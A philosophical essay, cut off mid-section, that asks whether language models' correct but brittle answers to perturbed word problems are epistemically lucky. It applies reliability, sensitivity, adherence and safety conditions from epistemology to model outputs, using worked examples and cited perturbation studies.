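# Are brittle correct answers lucky? Safety, sensitivity and reliability as conditions on machine understanding

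## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when someone changes it in a way that should not affect the answer. Suppose a baker makes 36 rolls in the morning and 48 in the afternoon, and packs them all into bags of six. Asked how many bags she fills, a model adds the rolls, divides 84 by six and correctly answers 14. Then someone adds the clause "twelve of the afternoon rolls have sesame seeds on top" and asks again. This time the model subtracts the twelve, divides 72 by six and answers 12.

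The baker is fictional, but real models have made this mistake. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) gave models a problem about Oliver, who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of them a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) rebuilt the test and found that adding a clause like this cut the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model, from 95.0% to 78.0%. Adding text of the same length without numbers left accuracy at 94.1%, so extra text alone does not explain the loss. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are less affected, though *DAGGER* (2026) still records losses of 14.2 to 19.9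 points for them on Bangla word problems. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026.

A small, deliberate change to a question is a *perturbation*. A *brittle success* is a correct result that a model loses under perturbations that should make no difference to the ability under test. The "should" matters, because an added sentence can change a question by accident. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) gives the example of Kim, who plants 80 cherry pits. Add that Kim's mother plants 20 more potatoes, and a later "she" could mean either woman. The researchers reworded the final question in such cases so that the original answer still held. (The baker packs "all of them" for the same reason.)

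Philosophers who study knowledge have long asked what separates a person who knows something from one who merely happens to be right. They call being right by accident *epistemic luck*. To apply this idea to the model, we need to check whether it was merely lucky with the plain rolls, and whether getting a sum right by luck rules out understanding it.

### How a model produces an answer

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how a model turns a *prompt*, the text someone gives it, into an answer. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses these to compute a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A decoding procedure then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation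 on the longer text until the answer is complete.

Many systems pick the next token by a weighted random draw. The weight of a token with score *s* is proportional to exp(*s*/*T*), where *T* is the *temperature*, which the operator sets. Suppose the model has just written that there are 84 rolls, and only two tokens can come next: "divide" with a score of 2 and "minus" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 73% and 27%. At 0.5, they are about 88% and 12%. If "minus" is drawn, it becomes part of the text the model continues. Two people can therefore type the same problem and get different answers.

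At temperature zero the procedure always takes the top-scoring token, so identical prompts should give identical answers, but they do not always. Servers handle requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. This changes the chosen token mostly when the model was already close to a tie. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model alone and then in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), and each time the two leading scores had been within 0.05 of each other. Because a written solution has many steps, even rare changes can affect many solutions. On school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the texts generated without the remedy they were testing differed in at least one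 token, though this need not change the final number. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) also reports that such numerical noise is negligible for tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

Sometimes a prompt looks the same but isn't, because the operator may have attached different instructions, retrieved documents or records of earlier conversations. The model computes its scores from all of this material.

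This variation across reruns is different from brittleness. A model might answer 14 every time in a hundred reruns of the plain problem, and 12 every time in a hundred reruns of the sesame version. Its success on the plain problem would then be perfectly repeatable but still brittle.

Researchers usually measure models with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and report the share that the model gets right. GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, has 1,319 test questions. A model could score 95% on it by solving each question 19 times out of 20, or by always solving the same 95% of the questions and never the rest. Repeated trials can distinguish these cases. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) reports such trials on multiple-choice benchmarks, where answers can be compared by a single letter. Small models often gave different answers when asked the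 same question again.

Repeating a question doesn't show what happens when the question changes. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled each template 50 ways to make 50 test sets that call for the same reasoning. The best and worst results of one model, Gemma2-9B, were more than 12 points apart. A model with a flat 80% chance on every question would show a spread at least as wide over 50 sets of 100, so the gap shows that failures are scattered across variants but is little evidence about any particular set. A more telling result is that 21 of the 25 models scored on the high side of their own range on the original questions, which a single score per model would not have revealed. Mirzadeh and colleagues note that leaked test questions in the training data could explain this.

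### The stopped clock

In 1948 Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock at the moment when it happens to be right. The man gains a true belief about the time, but Russell denied that he has knowledge. OpenStax's *Knowledge*, which quotes the passage, adds that the clock is known for its reliability, so the man also has a good reason for his belief. In the University of Edinburgh's version (2024), a person comes downstairs, reads 8:20 on a reliable clock and is right, although the clock stopped exactly 24 hours earlier.

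Before 1963, most philosophers who analysed knowledge held that a person knows something if and only if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. Gettier (1963) argued against this analysis in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*. In one of his examples, Smith has excellent evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Smith infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. In fact Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, but almost nobody who considers the case thinks that he knows it.

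The trouble arises because ordinary justification makes a belief probable without guaranteeing that it is true. If knowledge required a guarantee, hardly any belief about the world would qualify, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* explains. Requiring that the reasoning contain no false steps does not solve the problem either. Pete believes a match will light when he strikes it because that brand has never failed him. The match is defective and friction could not have lit it, but a burst of radiation happens to ignite it as he strikes. Pete's belief was true by luck, even though all his evidence was true.

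One response is to consider, beyond the belief and its grounds, what would have happened if things had gone a little differently. A *nearby possibility* is a way things could easily have been, given how they are. When the man actually looks, a stopped clock and a running one show him the same time and give him the same true belief. But he could easily have looked ten minutes later. The stopped clock would still have shown the earlier time, and he would have believed it and been wrong. If the clock had been running, he would have read the later time and been right.

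Philosophers disagree about how many nearby possibilities have to go wrong before a true belief counts as lucky. For Mark Heller, it is enough that the belief is false in one possibility from a set that the context fixes. Duncan Pritchard's 2005 account requires it to be false in most of the nearby possibilities in which the person forms the belief in the same way. Others define luck by a lack of control, and every proposal has its critics. The difference between Heller's and Pritchard's standards matters a lot when the idea is applied to models. Suppose a model solves the baker problem and nineteen of twenty reworded versions. If reworded questions count as nearby possibilities, which itself needs an argument, the model's success is lucky by Heller's standard but not by Pritchard's. Epistemologists have also built more exact tests on the same idea, such as *safety*, which a belief has if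 it could not easily have been false. This sense of the word is unrelated to AI safety.

The clock is also an extreme case. A stopped twelve-hour clock is right for two of the 1,440 minutes in a day, whereas Llama-3.3-70B was right on 78% of problems that included the misleading clause. Calling such a model a stopped clock would assume what the comparison is supposed to show.

### Knowing that, understanding why, understanding a subject

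A child who copied the answer from a trustworthy neighbour would know that the baker fills 14 bags. Understanding seems to require more than this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorises many facts from a textbook, and so knows a lot while understanding very little.

The word "understanding" covers several states. Some philosophers take "I understand that the meeting is at two" to report either knowledge or one of the richer kinds of understanding. *Understanding why* is different. Someone who believes that an arsonist burned down a house, when faulty wiring caused the fire, does not understand why it burned, even if she is certain that it did. For the rolls, understanding why the answer is 14 would include seeing that every roll goes into a bag and that what is on top of it makes no difference. The sesame clause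 tests this point, which is why the model's mistake looks so damaging.

*Understanding a subject*, such as division or the causes of the First World War, is wider still. Stephen Grimm suggests thinking of such a subject as a system whose parts depend on one another. This kind of understanding comes in degrees, and people credit experts with it even when the experts hold some false beliefs about the field. One wrong answer about sesame seeds could therefore show that a model does not see why this answer is 14 without showing how well it understands arithmetic. The model may also have misunderstood the English and not the sum. Philosophers generally treat competence with words and their meanings as a separate topic, but a word problem tests it together with arithmetic.

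### The argument

The tempting thought about the baker problem can now take a more exact form:

1. Brittle success is lucky.
2. Luck of that kind is incompatible with understanding.
3. So a model whose success is brittle does not understand.

Mirzadeh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion differently. They take the models' fragility as a sign that the models match patterns from their training data rather than reason formally, and so ask whether the models have understood the mathematical concepts at all. The argument from luck needs no theory of what goes on inside a model, but "luck" must mean the same thing in both premises, and it is hard to find a definition that makes both plausible. If a single nearby failure is enough to make a success lucky, brittle successes easily qualify, but so do many human successes, and it becomes hard to believe that such luck excludes understanding. A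 stricter definition makes that premise more plausible, but fewer of the models' successes then count as lucky. Even if the argument works, brittleness over distracting clauses in word problems could at most show a lack of understanding in that area.

Whether brittle success is lucky depends partly on definitions and on which altered questions are close enough to the original to count. It also depends on how models respond to altered questions and how they reached their correct answers. Qu and Gomes looked inside Llama-3.3-70B and found four orderly stages, from stripping away the story to computing the result. An irrelevant clause corrupts the second stage, where the model selects which operations to perform. If that is correct, a right answer to the plain problem may, unlike a stopped clock's correct reading, come from a process that works, even though a distracting clause would have made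 it fail.

The claim that luck excludes understanding needs its own support, even if luck excludes knowledge. Until this century, epistemologists agreed almost unanimously that luck excludes knowledge, but several now argue that understanding can survive at least some luck. The evidence includes thought experiments about people who come to understand something by a fluke, surveys of how people judge such stories, and theories of what understanding requires. Studies of human fragility are also relevant, because if schoolchildren who understand division are also misled by the sesame seeds, brittleness cannot rule out understanding in a model unless it rules it out in the children.

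The argument does not require a language model to have beliefs, although the philosophers' definitions are stated in terms of belief. A clock has no beliefs, but it can still show the right time by accident. Similarly, one can ask whether the procedure that produced the answer 14 could easily have produced a wrong one. Chacón Sartori (2026) takes this approach in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*. He applies terms such as epistemic luck to models' outputs and asks whether those outputs meet the functional criteria by which people ordinarily attribute understanding, leaving aside whether a machine has inner experience. In one of his tests, a model recommended a software change that did make the program run faster, but not for the reason the model gave. He counts this as a lucky success regardless of what the model believed, if anything.

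Talking about answers suits the first premise better than the second, because understanding is a state of the person or system that answers. Readers who think only conscious beings can understand anything will already accept the conclusion, so they will learn nothing from the argument. For everyone else, "understand" has to mean something a system could show in its behavior, such as giving the right answer for the right reason and then handling the next case correctly.

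## Reliability, sensitivity and safety as tests of a correct answer

Epistemologists have proposed several conditions for telling knowledge from a lucky true belief, and a correct answer can meet some of them and fail others. For example, a model might be asked how many pencils a teacher has left if she has five boxes of eight pencils and gives away six pencils. The model works out 5 × 8 − 6 and correctly answers 34. The conditions can be applied to the model by reading "believes" as "gives as its answer". In the formulas, *p* stands for a proposition, B(*p*) means that someone believes *p*, and ¬ means "not".

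### Reliability

One old idea is that a belief amounts to knowledge only if it comes from a method that usually gets things right. Frank Ramsey sketched it in a text published in 1931, and in 1973 David Armstrong compared such a belief to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. The most influential version is Alvin Goldman's, from 1979. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains, Goldman was analysing justification rather than knowledge. He proposed that a belief is justified if the mental process that caused it yields mostly true beliefs. For a method M and a range of cases C, reliability is

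R(M, C) = true beliefs that M yields in C ÷ all beliefs that M yields in C.

The belief is justified if this ratio is high enough. Goldman left the threshold vague, but it can be lower than 1 and has to be well above 0.5.

The theory seems to give the right result for wishful thinking. Suppose Arthur has good reason to believe two things that together entail *p*, but he never makes the connection and believes *p* only because he hopes it is true. His good reasons do not cause his belief, and hoping is an unreliable way to form beliefs, so on this theory his belief in *p* is unjustified.

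Laurence BonJour's clairvoyant, Norman, is the standard counterexample to the view that reliability is enough for justification. Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it or that such powers exist. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. BonJour denied that Norman is justified, even though a reliable process produced his belief. Goldman later replied that people judge a belief by comparing its source with mental lists of good and bad processes, and that clairvoyance resembles the processes on the bad list. This may explain the reaction to Norman, but it also implies that reliability alone does not settle what people will call justified.

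According to Grote, Genin and Sullivan's *Reliability in Machine Learning*, machine-learning researchers have their own notion of reliability, which is a model's accuracy on examples from the same statistical distribution as its training data. A test score is a good estimate of this accuracy if the test is large and its questions were not used to build or choose the model. On a test as long as GSM8K, with questions drawn at random, a score of 95% has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. The estimate may not hold for questions from a different distribution, such as problems with an added misleading clause.

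### High reliability without knowledge

A lottery has 10,000 tickets and one winner. Before hearing the result, a woman believes that her ticket has lost, because its chance of winning was so small. Anyone who reasons this way about every ticket is right 9,999 times out of 10,000. Yet most people deny that she knows her ticket has lost. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* points to two signs of this. It would be odd for her to say that she knows it, and odd for her to sell the ticket for a penny.

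Philosophers of law discuss a similar case, the Blue Bus. A bus knocks down a cyclist at night and drives off. Nobody saw its colour, but the Blue Bus Company runs 95 of the 100 buses on that road. Inferring from this that the bus was blue is a 95% reliable method. Many people still deny that it gives knowledge, and would not make the company pay on this evidence alone. They think a witness who saw a blue bus is better placed to know, even if she gets colours right at night only 90% of the time.

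Both cases show that a true belief from a highly reliable method can fall short of knowledge. They don't refute Goldman's theory of justification, since the woman may well be justified in thinking that she has lost. Someone who trusts the answer 34 only because the model scores 95% is relying on a statistic about many answers, much like the person who reasons from the size of the bus fleet. The model itself may be more like the witness, if its answer depended on the numbers in the problem.

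### Sensitivity and adherence

If the bus had been red, the witness would probably not have believed that it was blue. The person reasoning from the fleet would have believed it anyway. In 1981 Robert Nozick made this kind of dependence a condition on knowledge:

Sensitivity: ¬*p* □→ ¬B(*p*).

The arrow □→ forms a counterfactual, so the formula reads "if *p* had been false, the person would not have believed *p*". A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and philosophers evaluate the counterfactual by considering the closest possible world in which *p* is false. If the person still believes *p* there, the belief is insensitive.

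The method has to stay the same in the comparison. Collin (2018), in *Towards an Account of Epistemic Luck for Necessary Truths*, repeats Nozick's example of a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, so she would still have believed he was well. But she knows he is well because she can see him, so the comparison should consider what she would have believed by looking at him if he had been ill.

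In the lottery case, the sensitivity condition implies, as expected, that the woman does not know her ticket lost. If it had won, she would still have believed that it had lost until she heard the result. The condition does worse with sceptical possibilities. A person who knows that she has hands can infer that she is not a handless brain in a vat, fed with false experiences. But if she were one, she would still believe that she was not, so this belief is insensitive. Nozick accepted that she can know the premise, see that the conclusion follows, and still not know the conclusion. Critics regard this as a serious problem.

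Some lucky beliefs also pass the sensitivity test. Mary takes her temperature with a faulty thermometer, which happens to show the correct 38°C. In the closest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her before she forms any belief. Her belief is therefore sensitive, although the thermometer could easily have misled her on another occasion.

Nozick added a companion condition, *adherence*: *p* □→ B(*p*). Adherence requires that if *p* were still true in slightly different circumstances, the person would still believe it. *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge* (Stern, 2021), which Stern withdrew over a later technical definition, states the condition in terms of the closest worlds where *p* is true. These must include worlds besides the actual one, or every true belief would satisfy adherence automatically.

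Nozick illustrated the need for adherence with a dictator whose assassination the newspapers report and then falsely deny. One man reads the first edition and happens to miss all the denials. Had the dictator lived, the man would not have believed him dead. But he could easily have seen a denial and changed his mind, and Nozick was reluctant to say that he knows. The man is in some ways like a model that solves the plain baker problem and would have lost the answer after one more clause. (A denial in the newspaper is at least a reason to change one's mind, which sesame seeds are not.)

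The closest thing to a counterexample is an everyday case. A woman sees a car coming and plainly knows that it is coming, but she could easily have been watching a squirrel instead and formed no belief about the car. Nozick can plausibly reply that she would then not have been using the same method, which is looking at the road. But this reply makes the verdict depend on how we describe her method.

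### Safety

In 1999 Ernest Sosa proposed turning Nozick's conditional around:

Safety: B(*p*) □→ *p*.

Safety requires that if the person were to believe *p*, *p* would be true. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is equivalent to "if not B, then not A", which would make safety and sensitivity the same condition. Counterfactuals do not obey this rule. In David Lewis's example, Olga would still have gone to a party if Boris had gone, but Boris would have gone if Olga had stayed at home. Then "if Boris had gone, Olga would have gone" is true, but "if Olga had not gone, Boris would not have gone" is false.

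Timothy Williamson wrote in 2000 that someone who knows could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. Let *n* be the number of nearby cases in which the person believes *p* by the same method, and *f* the number of these in which *p* is false. The strong form of safety, which Sosa and Williamson hold, requires *f* = 0. The weak form requires only that *f*/*n* be small, and Duncan Pritchard's later formulation adds that none of the errors may be among the very closest possibilities. Counting cases is a simplification, because there is no natural list of possibilities and some may deserve more weight than others.

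Roderick Chisholm described a man who sees a white, fluffy animal in a field and concludes that the field contains a sheep. The animal is a dog, but a real sheep is lying behind a rock. His belief is true and reasonable, but it is unsafe because the sheep could easily have been somewhere else while the dog stood in the same place. Safety also avoids Nozick's problem with the brain in a vat. If the woman is not such a brain in any nearby world, she could not easily have been wrong about that, and she can know both that she has hands and what follows from it.

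Some safe beliefs still look lucky. In an example of Jennifer Lackey's that Collin discusses, Penelope is guessing the final answer on a quiz show. Whenever she is in doubt, she picks the answer printed in purple. The producer, Gustaf, has his own fixation and always prints the winning answer in purple. Neither knows about the other's habit, and neither would easily have behaved differently, so Penelope could not easily have got the answer wrong. Her answer is still a lucky guess. A model that exploits an accidental pattern in a benchmark might be in the same position if the pattern holds in all the nearby questions.

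A lottery belief can be weakly safe without being strongly safe. Suppose the 10,000 possible draws are all nearby. The woman's belief that her ticket lost is false in only one of them, so *f*/*n* is 0.0001 and the belief is weakly safe. It is not strongly safe, because she would have won if a few numbered balls had fallen differently. Ochoa (2025) therefore argues in *Safety, Lotteries, and Failures of the Imagination* that an account that requires truth only in most nearby cases cannot explain why lottery beliefs fall short of knowledge.

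Ochoa's main target, however, is the strong form. In an imaginary Intergalactic Lottery, the winning number has one digit for each planet in a vast federation, and each planet takes nearly 5,000 years to choose its digit. Annie reasons from the odds that her ticket has lost, and it has, with every digit different from the winner's. A world in which she won would differ from ours on an astronomical number of planets, so it is very far from ours. Her belief is therefore safe, but she seems to know no more than the holder of an ordinary ticket. Ochoa concludes that either lottery beliefs are not lucky or epistemic luck does not consist in unsafe belief. The case depends on measuring closeness by how much of the world would have to change. A defender of safety could use a different measure, but would have to justify it.

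If anything with a non-zero chance of happening happens in some nearby world, the strong form also implies that almost no belief about the future is safe. Answers sampled from a language model would face the same problem. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a wrong answer is always possible unless the operator cuts off the unlikely tokens. Without such a cutoff, every sampled answer would be unsafe, even if the model errs only once in a billion runs.

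Counting only likely errors as nearby avoids this result but creates another problem. John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio describe Plumpton, who makes a very long series of deductions, with a small chance of error at each. If each of 200 steps has a 0.5% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%, so the conclusion looks unsafe even though each step looks safe. Williamson responds by separating safety from probability. He argues that a person is safe from being shot only if there is no risk of it from anyone, since many small risks can add up to a large one. On this view, Plumpton may know his conclusion despite the high chance of error, provided that he makes no error in any nearby world. This preserves knowledge by long deduction, but it means that error rates alone can never prove an answer safe.

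Williamson does not offer safety as a mechanical test. He holds that we already rely on judgments about who knows what when we decide which cases are similar enough to matter. He thinks that anyone who tried to settle individual cases by applying the definition alone would probably get them wrong. Williamson, one of safety's main defenders, would therefore distrust applying it to a model's answers. But Pritchard intends his condition to avoid the circularity of relying on judgments about knowledge.

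### Truths that could not have been false

The proposition that 5 × 8 − 6 = 34 is true in every possible world. Nobody could believe it falsely, so every belief in it is safe. Sensitivity cannot be tested, because that would require a world where the proposition is false. Collin counts such beliefs as trivially sensitive, while Nozick conceded that his sensitivity condition does not apply to them.

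Yet people can be lucky about arithmetic. In Pritchard's example, Mathema works out 12 × 13 on a calculator that, unknown to him, displays numbers at random. It shows 156 and he believes it. His belief is as safe as any belief can be, but he does not know that 12 × 13 = 156. A reliability condition correctly rules this out as knowledge, since a random calculator is almost always wrong over a range of sums. Adherence rules it out too, because if Mathema had used the calculator a moment later, 12 × 13 would still have been 156 but he would probably have believed something else.

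Most defenders of safety respond by widening it. Under *globalised safety*, every belief the same method would produce in nearby cases must be true, whichever proposition it concerns. Mathema could easily have believed that 12 × 13 = 157, so his actual belief is unsafe. Williamson's version also covers beliefs that someone reaches in a slightly different way, if they concern propositions close to the original one.

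It is hard to decide which other beliefs are relevant. If all of them were, hardly anyone would know anything, because people could always easily have been wrong about something. In *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, Zhao argues that no choice gets every case right, and compares two people who rely on what someone tells them.

Roger has a friend, Novak, who works for the British intelligence service MI6 and is a reliable source on every topic but one. Novak falsely believes that MI6 keeps human brains in vats. To hide this from Roger, Novak tells him that MI6 does not, which is true. Roger believes the truth only because Novak's lie and Novak's mistake cancel out. But Roger's belief could not easily have been false. The only obvious way to count it as unsafe is to also consider another belief he could easily have formed, the false belief that Novak believes what he said.

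Stella is a schoolteacher who privately rejects evolution on religious grounds. She teaches it from carefully prepared notes, and her school requires her to say she believes it. Her pupils seem to learn from her that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, but they could also easily have formed the false belief that Stella believes what she teaches. If false beliefs of that kind count against safety, the pupils lose their knowledge, and if they do not, Roger's lucky belief is safe. One might object that Novak is trying to deceive his listener and Stella is not. Zhao replies that the cases do not differ in either sense of "deceive", because both speakers intend to convey something they think is false and both leave their listeners with a true belief.

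The dilemma is less damaging for sums. In the pencil problem, the obvious rival beliefs are that the answer is 28 or 40, and we can see that they matter without a theory of testimony. On behalf of Williamson's version, Zhao considers a rule that would fit such cases, on which two propositions are close only if they always answer the same question. The rule makes "157" relevant to Mathema's "156", although it would not help with Roger. Even for arithmetic, we still have to decide when an edited problem counts as the same question.

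Globalised safety has a further weakness. Collin imagines Joe, who believes whatever a toy fortune-telling ball displays. By chance, the ball displays only identity statements that are true in every possible world, such as "water is H₂O". All of Joe's nearby beliefs are true, so he passes the globalised test, but he has no idea whether the ball can be trusted.

Collin's own repair replaces the possibilities that ordinary safety considers, ways the world could have been, with ways the world might be, as far as the person has worked out by pure reasoning. Some of these are in fact impossible. For example, "5 × 8 − 6 = 28" remains open for someone who has not done the sum. Collin measures nearness from a partial description that states only how the person formed the belief. Contradicting this description adds distance, but filling in its gaps does not. Joe's way of forming beliefs includes facts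 about the ball but none about water, so descriptions on which water is something else are as near as the truth, and his belief is unsafe.

Applied to Mathema, this means asking what would happen if 12 × 13 were not 156. Collin maintains that a working calculator would then display a different number, since it displays 156 because that is the product. A calculator that produced 156 at random would have no such connection to the facts. Some readers will doubt that anyone can say what a machine would do if arithmetic were different. The proposal is also least developed for knowledge gained by reasoning, the case that matters most for models. Once a person has correctly ruled out every other answer by reasoning, no open possibilities remain to be tested, and Collin leaves this kind of knowledge to a separate theory. When a referee raised a calculation in which two mistakes cancel out, Collin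 replied that the person lacks justification and did not try to explain the luck with the new condition.

A simpler remedy is to test a different proposition. Let *q* be the proposition that the answer to the question on the page is 34. Unlike 5 × 8 − 6 = 34, *q* could have been false, because the page could have contained another question. If the problem had mentioned six boxes and the model had still answered 34, it would have given *q* as its answer when *q* was false. The ordinary safety and sensitivity conditions can therefore help test the model's answer.

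This remedy catches a model that repeats an answer regardless of the question, but not Mathema. Safety for *q* concerns only cases where he arrives at the same number. In most nearby cases the sum on the page is still 12 × 13, so 156 is correct whenever the calculator happens to show it. If the page had contained a different sum, the calculator would probably not have shown 156, so his belief probably passes the sensitivity test too. Testing *q* therefore supplements adherence and globalised safety but cannot replace them.

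### What the two kinds of edit test

An *answer-preserving edit* leaves the correct answer at 34, for example by giving the teacher a name or making two of the pencils red. An *answer-changing edit* changes the answer, for example by adding a sixth box. The proposition under test, *q*, remains true after an answer-preserving edit and becomes false after an answer-changing one, so the two kinds of edit are relevant to different conditions. "Simple safety" here means safety for *q* alone, without the globalised extension.

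| Error | Simple safety | Sensitivity | Adherence | Globalised safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number after an answer-preserving edit | No violation | No violation | Violation | Violation |
| Repeats 34 after an answer-changing edit | Violation | Violation, if no case with a different answer is closer | No violation | Violation |
| Another wrong number after an answer-changing edit | No violation | No violation | No violation | Violation |

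The table assumes that the edited problem is nearby and that the model uses the same method on it. Suppose the model answers 32 because it subtracts the two red pencils. Simple safety concerns only cases in which the model answers 34, so this error does not violate it. Adherence fails because *q* is still true and the model does not give it as the answer. Globalised safety fails because the model's answer is false. If the model gave no answer, adherence would still fail but globalised safety would not.

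The baker's sesame seeds also leave the correct answer unchanged, so the model's change from 14 to 12 counts against adherence and globalised safety. It does not count against simple safety or sensitivity, so simple safety does not support the claim that brittle success is lucky in this case.

A failure of adherence may not amount to harmful luck. Collin lists several kinds of luck that do not prevent knowledge. A detective may come across a suspect's DNA by chance and still learn from it who was at the scene. A person who can think only because of a lucky recovery from a head injury can still know things. Luck rules out knowledge when the belief is true by luck, given how the person formed it. A model that was lucky not to meet a distracting clause might be like the detective, who was lucky to get clean evidence. Globalised safety is the better basis for the charge of luck, because under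 it the wrong answer to the altered problem counts as one that the same method could easily have produced.

### Twenty edits

In an invented example, the model scores 95% on a benchmark and answers 34 to the pencil problem. A researcher makes 10 edits that preserve the answer and 10 that change it, and the model gets 6 of each right. On the other 4 answer-changing edits, it repeats 34 three times, including on the closest edit, and gives a different wrong number once. Assume that all 20 edits are nearby cases and that the model uses one method throughout. With the original question, there are 21 cases.

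| Condition | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability on the benchmark | 95% correct | High |
| Reliability on the edits | 12 of 20 correct, or 60% | Low |
| Simple safety for 5 × 8 − 6 = 34 | Cannot be false | Passes trivially |
| Sensitivity for 5 × 8 − 6 = 34 | No case in which it is false | Passes trivially, or does not apply |
| Simple safety for *q*, strong form | 34 is wrong in 3 of the 10 cases where it is the output | Fails |
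| Simple safety for *q*, weak form | 34 is right in 7 of 10 | Passes if 70% is enough |
| Simple safety for *q*, Pritchard's form | 34 is wrong on the closest answer-changing edit | Fails if that edit is very close |
| Sensitivity for *q* | 34 on the closest answer-changing edit | Fails |
| Adherence for *q* | 34 in 7 of the 11 cases where it is right | Fails |
| Globalised safety, strong form | 8 of 21 answers wrong | Fails |
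| Globalised safety, weak form | 13 of 21 answers right, or 62% | Passes only if 62% is enough |

The 10 cases for simple safety are the original question, the 6 answer-preserving edits that the model got right, and the 3 answer-changing edits on which it repeated 34. Pritchard's version of globalised safety fails under the same assumption as his simple version. Collin's condition is not in the table because the counts do not show which possibilities the model's reasoning had ruled out.

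If all 4 of the model's errors on the answer-changing edits were instead numbers other than 34, its accuracy would still be 60%, and its results for adherence and globalised safety would not change. But it would output 34 in 7 cases and be right in all of them, so *q* would pass sensitivity and even the strong form of simple safety. Accuracy figures alone don't distinguish these two models, so to apply the conditions, researchers also have to report which wrong answers a model gave.

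A program that always prints 34 is like the stopped clock. It gets all 10 answer-preserving edits right, so it satisfies adherence, but it gets all 10 answer-changing edits wrong, so it fails sensitivity and the strong form of simple safety. It would get full marks on a test consisting only of irrelevant additions and changes of wording.

### The generality problem

The result of the calculation depends on assuming that the model used the same method on every edit and that 20 edits were the right range of cases. Conee and Feldman point out in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that anyone who judges beliefs by the process behind them has to identify that process clearly. But the process behind any belief belongs to many types at once. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of someone who believes that she is looking at a computer. Her belief comes from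 vision, from vision in favourable conditions, and from vision in favourable conditions at this particular place and time. These types may differ in reliability.

The answer 34 has several reliability figures for the same reason. The model is 95% reliable over benchmark questions, 60% over the 20 edits, and 70% over the cases in which it outputs 34. It is 100% reliable over repeated runs of this exact prompt if the system gives the same output every time. All of these figures are correct, but anyone who uses one to judge the answer has to say why that description of the method is the relevant one.

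Grote and colleagues describe one proposal to measure reliability only over circumstances similar to the actual one, but over a wide enough range to show that the connection between input and output is no accident. This rules out the single-prompt figure of 100% and makes the 95% benchmark score less relevant than the results on the edits. It leaves open how similar a question has to be to count.

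Safety has the same problem, as Williamson acknowledges. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with someone who looks at a pencil on a desk and slowly backs away until it is a blur. If looking from close up and from far away are the same method, then her errors at a distance make even her close-up belief unsafe, which is absurd. Williamson therefore distinguishes methods finely, by features of the surroundings that the person may not be able to detect, whereas Nozick required that people be able to tell their own methods apart.

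For a language model, a distracting clause may be like the distance from the desk. If so, the model used one method on the plain rolls and a worse one on the sesame rolls, and its failure on the sesame rolls does not make its success on the plain ones unsafe. If it used the same method on both, the failure counts against the safety of that success. Qu and Gomes's finding about Llama-3.3-70B fits either description. The model went through the same stages both times, which suggests one method, but the clause corrupted one stage, much as distance blurs the pencil.

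## Which altered questions count as close

Even if a model uses the same method for the plain rolls and the sesame rolls, its mistake about the sesame rolls makes its correct answer about the plain rolls lucky only if the sesame problem is nearby. Whether an answer is lucky can therefore depend on which altered questions count as nearby, even if the model's behavior stays the same. Suppose a model solves the plain problem and 90 rewordings of it, but fails 10 versions that contain an irrelevant clause. If only the rewordings are nearby, the model makes no nearby errors. If all 100 altered versions are nearby, it errs in 10% of them, so its correct answer is lucky by Heller's standard but not by Pritchard's 2005 standard. If only the versions with an irrelevant clause are nearby, the answer is lucky by both standards.

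Robustness in engineering is relative in the same way. Grote and colleagues describe a model as robust only to a stated range of changes, which depends on what people can reasonably expect in the setting where they use the model.

### The Covid classifier

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained neural networks to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays, copying the methods of several published systems. The images of Covid patients came from an online collection that drew on figures in scientific papers, while those of people without Covid came from the US National Institutes of Health. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore separated the two groups in the training data, even if it had nothing to do with the disease. The networks did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive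 performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

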